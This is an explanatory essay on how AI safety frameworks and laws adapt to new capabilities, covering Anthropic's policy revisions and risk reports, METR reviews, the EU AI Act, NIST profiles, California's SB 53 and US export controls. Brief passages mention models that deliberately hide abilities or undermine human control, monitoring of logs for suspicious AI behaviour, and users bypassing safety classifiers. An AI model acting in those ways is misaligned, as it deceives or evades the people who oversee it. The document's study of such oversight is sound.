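Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to change the public report. Anthropic's policy did not yet require an outside review, so this was a voluntary trial.

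The second report followed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one, whereas a company that published only its plans could have kept such a failure private.

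Some roadmap goals have also produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but declared the goal complete in October 2026. This supports the idea that a goal can motivate people without being binding, although Anthropic both chose the comparison and judged the result.

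### Redefining the research threshold

The remaining threshold for AI research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve. Version 3.1 specifies the first meaning.

In the current text's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so training improves ninefold. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI was contributing much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling,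 and further acceleration must look likely.

Version 3.4 also settled what happens if AI tools make research much faster but some other input, such as the supply of chips, slows down, so that the overall rate of progress might not change. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress might then continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

That makes the threshold harder to reach. The change fits the stated aim of detecting when AI begins to improve itself dramatically, but it fits some of the attached safeguards less well. One requires logging all critical development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The need for this depends on how much of the work AI does, even if overall progress is no faster.

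### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called exceeding that factor "plausible", though Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that the figures for one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic did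 appear to have crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of Anthropic's filings to the US securities regulator while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold. In another amendment the next day, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

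Both statements can be true, because either an expected change in the company's pace or one model's abilities can meet the threshold. Using forecasts is sensible because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research has already happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and the company did not reveal which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its work.

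Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news brief, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. At this threshold the company plans ambitious security research, the logging described above, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better testing of its filters and public reports on all of these. Activation did not mean a pause. The policy only recommends that the industry protect against theft by top-tier states and against malicious employees with full access, including the insiders that the 2025 footnote removed from ASL-3.

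Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably does not apply either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

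Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for a danger that calls for stopping altogether. Amodei replies that the wait is an experiment and a first step, that the company may lengthen it, and that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

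These delays are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without a binding promise. They are weaker evidence that the policy works, because Anthropic chose how long they lasted and the policy has no test of whether six weeks or 14 days is enough.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The first version graded models from low to critical risk in four areas and barred the company from releasing a model that still rated high after safeguards. The second version kept only the high and critical levels, and allowed release at the high level once OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left other policies to cover it. It also named new subjects for research, such as models that deliberately hide their abilities.

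Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a level of security for each threshold and added a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Google DeepMind mostly added requirements in these revisions, while OpenAI expanded some of its requirements and reduced others. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework about five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, which is nearly the same subject. Because there was no common standard, neither company had to explain the difference.

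OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, replaced their frameworks with new editions instead of adding supplements. Both also took competitors' safeguards into account. Under the second version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that its measures protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. If every company may loosen its requirements in response to the least careful one, a single weak framework can weaken the others.

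### Rules written by the company they bind

Aviation companies also help write the standards they follow, but competitors have to agree on the text and regulators decide whether to accept it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to invite objections first or answer them, both of which the FAA did for its high-altitude rule.

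Anthropic can correct its safety policy quickly. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, whereas the aviation software standard DO-178 has had four editions in about 30 years. Several of the 2026 changes strengthened outside checks. In April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers, although Mowshowitz notes that it did not demand one for the August report.

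Other changes tightened some requirements and loosened others. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to 200 employees. The policy relies partly on those employees to object if the public version is misleading.

Frequent revision can also leave passages that do not fit together. The policy requires external review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. In November the company met the threshold because of models it had not yet released, so the requirement may not apply yet. The list of plans for that threshold includes external review, but a footnote calls the list a summary that creates no separate commitments.

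METR has continued its reviews under voluntary agreements with varying terms. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators had much greater access and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern but also what a company protecting its commercial lead would want. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about which motive explains the redactions.

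The November decision appeared in a share prospectus, where US law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

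## How do AI laws and public standards take in new capabilities?

Anthropic can replace its safety framework as soon as its board approves a new text, but a law often takes years to pass and may take as long to amend. So legislators have left some parts of recent AI laws for officials, committees or the companies themselves to update.

### A product-safety law with a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. Like the EU's rules for toys and lifts, it regulated products mainly by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses of AI and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, would have to manage the systems' risks, check their data and make human oversight possible.

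ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act. A large language model has no single intended purpose, because the same model can write poems, computer code or rejection letters. The negotiators kept the product rules and added a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", which has applied since August 2025. All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

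The new chapter covered a missing subject and left the older product rules in place, much as a supplement would.

### Who can change which part

| Part of the EU rules | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| High-risk uses within the eight listed areas, such as employment | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
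| New areas of high-risk use, and banned practices | Parliament and the Council, by passing a law |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Its drafters, with the Commission assessing the result |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, with the Commission deciding whether to recognise them |

The computing threshold is likely to become outdated quickly. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after two years developers could match today's models with a ninth of the computing power. A model as capable as one now above the threshold could then fall below it.

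The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out the current procedure for changing the threshold but left the threshold itself unchanged. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

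Banning a practice takes a new law. The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, with exceptions for general tools that have adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The whole amendment went from proposal to adoption in less than eight months, so EU legislators can move fast, though they were working to a deadline in the original Act.

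The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. Wider evaluations of the Act are due in August 2028 and August 2029, by which time companies will probably have released several more generations of models.

### The code of practice

The chapter on general-purpose models is short, and most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies and other groups and finished in July 2025. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, so they have to assess cyberattacks and manipulation for the EU even if their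 own policies don't cover them.

The code is optional, like the means of compliance that aviation regulators accept. But it has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption that the company complies.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is supposed to encourage revisions of the code as standards emerge. A revision needs no vote in Parliament, so the code is the easiest place to add a new danger or testing method. However, a company that dislikes a revision could decline to sign it. The Commission could previously approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, but the July amendment removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect.

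### Late standards and moved deadlines

For high-risk systems, the Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay in producing them to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that existing international work did not cover.

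In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut. If national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, the committee can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The aviation committee writing ED-324 instead worked through about 1,800 comments before its next ballot. The shortcut gives companies a text sooner, but they may build their processes around passages that reviewers have already criticised.

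The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that reference to 14 October 2026, more than three years after the Commission requested the standard. Quality management was probably one of the easier subjects, because a company's procedures depend less on the technology than its tests for accuracy or robustness do.

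Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but hardly any standards existed by then. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the rules apply only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in case that took too long. Parliament and the Council dropped this condition but kept the final dates, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

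The trigger would have spared companies from having to comply before standards explained how. But it would also have let a slow standards committee delay the law, and many committee members work for companies that the law would bind. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the new dates are unconditional. They give the committees a firmer deadline, although legislators have shown that they will move a date if the standards are late.

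A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The aviation rule for modified aircraft works similarly and has a similar weakness. A company might replace the language model inside its product every few months, and someone will have to decide whether each replacement, or several together, counts as a significant change.

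The amendment also changed how the Act fits with other product laws. It moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. Aviation already had a similar arrangement. For other products, the Commission can waive particular AI Act duties where existing product law protects people equally well. This should reduce duplication, but officials will have to keep more texts consistent whenever the technology changes.

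### Testing the categories on an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one as it goes and using tools such as email or a web browser. Suppose a software firm builds an office agent on another company's language model and sells it to an employer.

The Act covers this product even though its definitions don't mention agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act regulates the model's developer under the general-purpose chapter and the agent's provider under the product rules. The Commission takes the same view in guidance quoted by *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). But most of the product duties apply only if the agent is high-risk, which depends largely on its intended purpose.

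The agent will normally count as high-risk if the firm sells it for screening job applicants, but its status is less obvious if the firm sells it for "office work". Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that an exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the excluded use. Regulators would also assess linked components as one system, so the firm could not avoid the rules by dividing the agent into parts that look harmless. The guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation of the law rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

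Now suppose the firm consistently excludes recruitment, but the employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. Under the Act, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to share documentation and give technical access, but the Act exempts a firm that clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The party with the most duties could therefore be the one that knows least about the system. Another provision requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on technical help, but it is unclear how much that would achieve when the supplier never wanted its product used this way.

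An agent may also end up in a high-risk use that nobody intended. The employer might ask the agent to arrange interviews for a vacancy, and the agent might rank the 200 applicants and invite only the top ten. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents find new ways to reach a goal while running. This criticism goes too far for agents sold for general use, which the draft guidelines treat as high-risk by default. It is stronger for agents whose providers have excluded the high-risk uses on paper. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the same guidelines to mean that a system is high-risk under the list of uses only if its intended purpose is on the list.

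The July amendment mentions agents once, in a list of codes showing which kinds of AI each independent assessment body is qualified to assess. "Agentic AI" appears in the last code, for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". But an earlier code covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most current agents, so an assessment body could reasonably be unsure which code it needs. The Commission can fix this by delegated act.

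The standards matter more in practice. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that they should address agents explicitly, with human oversight as the first priority. A recruiter can check one candidate ranking before acting on it, but nobody can usefully approve each of the hundreds of small steps an agent may take in an hour. The Act's definitions have worked reasonably well for agents. The remaining gap comes from assuming that a provider can fix a system's purpose in advance and that a person can follow what the system does.

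### What a management-system standard can cover

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in December 2023. Companies anywhere can adopt it and pay an independent auditor to certify them. It applies to the organisation, which has to set objectives for its use of AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

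A standard of this kind rarely needs rewriting when the technology changes. If a company's office AI agent became able to find security flaws in other people's software, ISO/IEC 42001 would already require the company to reconsider the risks. An auditor could check whether it had done so, whether someone with authority had approved the result, and whether staff had carried out the agreed measures.

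The auditor could not use the standard to decide whether the agent was safe enough to sell, because the standard sets no capability thresholds, required test scores or limits on acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own risk criteria, so two certified companies could assess the same agent, reach opposite decisions and both keep their certificates. The Overarching Properties have a similar weakness.

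This also helps explain why Europe wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting the international text. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights whether or not a company has chosen them as objectives. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith describes the European standard as home-grown and explains that "quality" in it means compliance with the law. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures, but it can't assume they satisfy the Act.

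National standards bodies vote on changes to ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. Only each company's own risk assessment can change quickly.

### NIST's profiles

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Its main public guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and each function into numbered outcomes. Measure 2.11, for example, is about evaluating fairness and bias.

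NIST publishes profiles that adapt its AI risk framework to particular technologies and sectors. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates the generative AI profile to July 2024, 18 months after the core text. The profile describes 12 risks, such as false information that a model presents confidently, and suggests actions to manage them. Each action is numbered after the outcome in the core text that it serves, so GV-1.1-001 is the first action under Govern 1.1. The supplements to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, follow the structure of their core text in much the same way.

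Profiles closely resemble supplements, but a supplement replaces core text that does not suit a new technique, while a profile only adds suggestions. If an assumption in the framework became false, a profile could include advice on working around it but could not remove it. Conflicts between profiles also do less immediate harm than conflicts between supplements, because no regulator approves products against profiles.

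NIST has started several related documents since late 2025:

| Date | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Profile on cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft |
| April 2026 | Profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water | Concept note |
| August 2026 | Method for designing evaluations of AI systems | First public draft |

The cybersecurity profile is based on a different framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST (2025) divides the profile into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) stresses that it supplements existing frameworks rather than replacing them. The law firm also expects that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a benchmark, which would give the voluntary profile some legal weight. NIST is separately adapting its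 catalogue of security controls to AI.

An electricity company that wants an AI agent to respond to cyberattacks might therefore consult two frameworks, two or three profiles and a set of adapted controls. NIST seems aware of the problem. In the concept note for its *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) use such an agent as an example, promise to reconcile definitions across the related fields, and ask readers to report contradictions in the existing guidance.

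The August draft is for organisations whose needs do not fit a standard test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. The method could cover new capabilities because users choose what to test, but their results would be harder to compare.

NIST is also revising the core framework, originally because of a White House instruction rather than new capabilities. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, reported in March that NIST had not published a version 1.1 and that the four functions remained. NIST controls the profiles and can issue them fairly quickly, but the White House can redirect the whole project. Neither the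 framework nor its profiles specify how much risk is too much.

### California makes company frameworks compulsory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

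SB 53 specifies the subjects a company's framework has to cover, including capability thresholds, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. The law makes previously voluntary promises enforceable but sets no minimum strength for them. The company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore adapt to a new capability almost immediately, but it can also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons.

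*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a response to uncertainty. Legislators may write the wrong rules into law if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Legislators can then use the evidence to write stricter laws.

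That reasoning is sound if officials can verify what companies tell them. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. They also identify AI that fully automates AI research as a new challenge for the state. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so they may share the weaknesses of California's model as well as its strengths.

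SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This should help if new training methods make the computing threshold obsolete. But the legislature has to pass a bill to change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold itself. The review also concerns which developers are covered more than what they must do. Addressing a new kind of danger from a company already covered would require separate legislation or a voluntary change to the company's framework.

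### Export controls stretched to cover a running model

The US government's fastest response to a new capability in 2026 relied on an old law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the order gave officials 60 days to decide how to identify such models and provided for 30 days of government access. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

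Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. The government feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the bypass method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

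The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export control regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. How well they fit depends on what the government considered the export to be:

- The model's weights fit best, because they are a piece of technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so this reading would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
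- Dangerous answers fit less clearly. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack, but most answers are harmless.
- Merely using the model fits worst. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

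Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending the law to the mere use of a model, which is the weakest of these readings. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because officials used old rules for a new purpose.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and has often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This order was broader than the earlier ones. The FAA's special conditions also deal with one product at a time, but the agency publishes them and normally invites comments. Other AI developers could not read the Commerce order to learn what would make their own models unacceptable.

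The government lifted the ban on 1 July, but it had already affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for approval before a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, likewise concluded that voluntary review had become required oversight.

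Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not make it public. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. The executive branch can change such a framework overnight, which is useful in an emergency but leaves companies unable to plan and the public unable to tell whether officials are treating competitors alike.

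### Proposals in November 2026

The proposals that followed would give such powers a clearer legal basis. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. At the state level, Singer and colleagues' November report focuses on how to implement SB 53, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and which incidents officials should examine first.

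The federal legislation that Amodei proposed in November goes further. It would limit how fast AI can improve itself and adopt a broader principle of pacing the frontier. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, which resembles steps that a White House accord on superintelligence had already recommended across the industry. Limits on speed would be much harder to write into law, because officials would need an agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed its own definition twice between April and July 2026.

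## How should AI safety standards be built to change with capabilities?

Like Anthropic, people writing an industry-wide standard should expect to redefine their thresholds as they learn more, and they can decide in advance how to do it. Most of the experience they could draw on comes from aviation and other older industries, where conditions are different.

### How far the older record applies

Gupta (2020) summarises Will Hunt's report *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. Hunt interviewed people working in aviation and found a "gentle race to the top" on safety. An accident at one company damages travellers' confidence in the whole industry, so companies discourage one another from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus retracted it.

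This finding is a poor guide to how AI developers will behave on a standards committee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to competitors' safeguards in their frameworks, and a developer can treat a competitor's carelessness as a reason to do less about safety itself.

Hunt's forecast about timing has proved more accurate. In Fortune (2020), he called aviation's safety rules "deeply incompatible with A.I." and argued that editing their wording would not be enough without new research and technical standards. He expected that work to take years or even decades unless regulators got more resources and political leadership. Six years later, ED-324 is still a draft, and its first issue will leave out the most critical software.

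Later writers have identified several differences between aircraft and general-purpose AI, including that an aircraft system has a bounded job. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general model without a defined "operational envelope", because it has too many possible uses. She proposes borrowing a concept from automated driving, the "operational design domain", which is a written description of the conditions a system is designed for. A bank that uses a model to answer questions about accounts can write one, but the company that trained the model would find it much harder. The older methods therefore suit finished products better than the models they are built on.

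*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends the documentation and independent checks in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as an example for AI, but points out that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities and pose risks while still in development. An unfinished aircraft endangers few people outside the factory, but an AI company may use an unreleased model in its own research.

AI and aviation also differ in their accident statistics. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is below 1 in 98 million. Airline staff can report problems anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for signs of future accidents. AI developers could copy this reporting system, and they already have plenty of data on ordinary failures such as wrong answers. But they have no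 comparable record for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so a few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a standard works.

AI products also change much faster than airliners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 13 models that set a new record for overall ability between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days.

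The contrast between random failure and deliberate misuse is less clear-cut than it seems. Khlaaf warns against applying hardware safety methods to AI because those methods assume random failures, but aviation regulators already avoid using them for ordinary software for the same reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the FAA also guards against misuse, through access controls and personnel screening. But those measures apply to the limited number of people who get near an aircraft, while anyone can open a chatbot.

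Some specialists think AI developers have borrowed too little from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that developers adopted the safety case but tend to use it only when deciding whether to release a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". If developers leave out the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, success there is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

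The technical content of the older standards therefore transfers poorly to general-purpose AI, apart from basics such as documentation and independent checks. The record of how people maintained those standards is more useful, because the problems they had were not specific to aircraft. Committees lost track of why old rules existed, avoided changes that members might block, and did not make anyone responsible for the boundaries between documents.

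### How fast the documents and the models change

| Document | Time between editions or versions |
|---|---|
| DO-178 | 3, 7 and 19 years, then 15 years without a new edition |
| ED-324 | No first issue after about 7 years of work |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 to 13 months, with an average of about 4 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | About 9 and 7 months |

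In mid-2025 EUROCAE was still listing the end of that year as its target for ED-324, and the current target is a year later.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, to put AI models on a single scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by about 6 points a year.

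At 14 points a year, the record score would rise 42 points while a committee spent three years on a revision. That is about twice the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 with a score of 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150. The record then took about four months to rise another 5 points, to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155 in December 2025. Anthropic's average interval between policy versions is also four months.

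These figures are rough. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last of the 13 record-setting models, runs from 159 to 166, so a 5-point gap between two models is smaller than the 7-point interval for one of them. Published scores also change. The news site ProPakistani (2026) reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and Epoch's September data give 162.5. The trend rests on those 13 models and may not last. Extended to mid-November 2026, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1.

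The number of versions is an imperfect measure of how quickly guidance changes. One of Anthropic's new versions changed only a footnote, and the company did not need its competitors to agree. Between editions of DO-178, aviation regulators issued position papers and rulings on individual projects.

More importantly, the index measures ability, not whether a standard still fits. If a chatbot gained 14 points by getting better at law and chemistry, its developers might only need harder tests. But giving an existing model a memory that lasts for months could undermine every test that begins with a fresh conversation, even if the model's score hardly changed.

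A committee that works by consensus can't keep detailed tests current by revising a whole standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes the resulting dilemma between revising specific requirements as fast as the technology changes and referring to "best practices", which gives users and auditors little guidance.

One option is to put the parts of a standard that change at different speeds into separate documents. The core document would contain the objectives, and a smaller group would maintain a short document of current tests and thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that officials or standards bodies review cost and computing-power thresholds every three or six months.

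*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites the internet's TCP/IP protocols as a precedent. They came from an open process of repeated trial and improvement, and they outpaced OSI, a rival set of standards produced by a more rigid process. The paper warns that if standards bodies can't work faster, the largest companies' practices will become the standard by default. It also argues that standards developed quickly still need testing and the trust of the people who use them.

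A document that can be changed quickly is also risky. If the core requires developers to pass the current tests, whoever controls those tests controls how strict the standard is. A committee could reduce this risk by letting the smaller group tighten a test immediately but requiring public comment before the group loosens one.

### General principles that harden into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad requirements, such as reducing the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. Developers would decide how to comply, while regulators and independent experts monitored them closely. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise. Some could be specific from the start, such as which information developers must report about their models.

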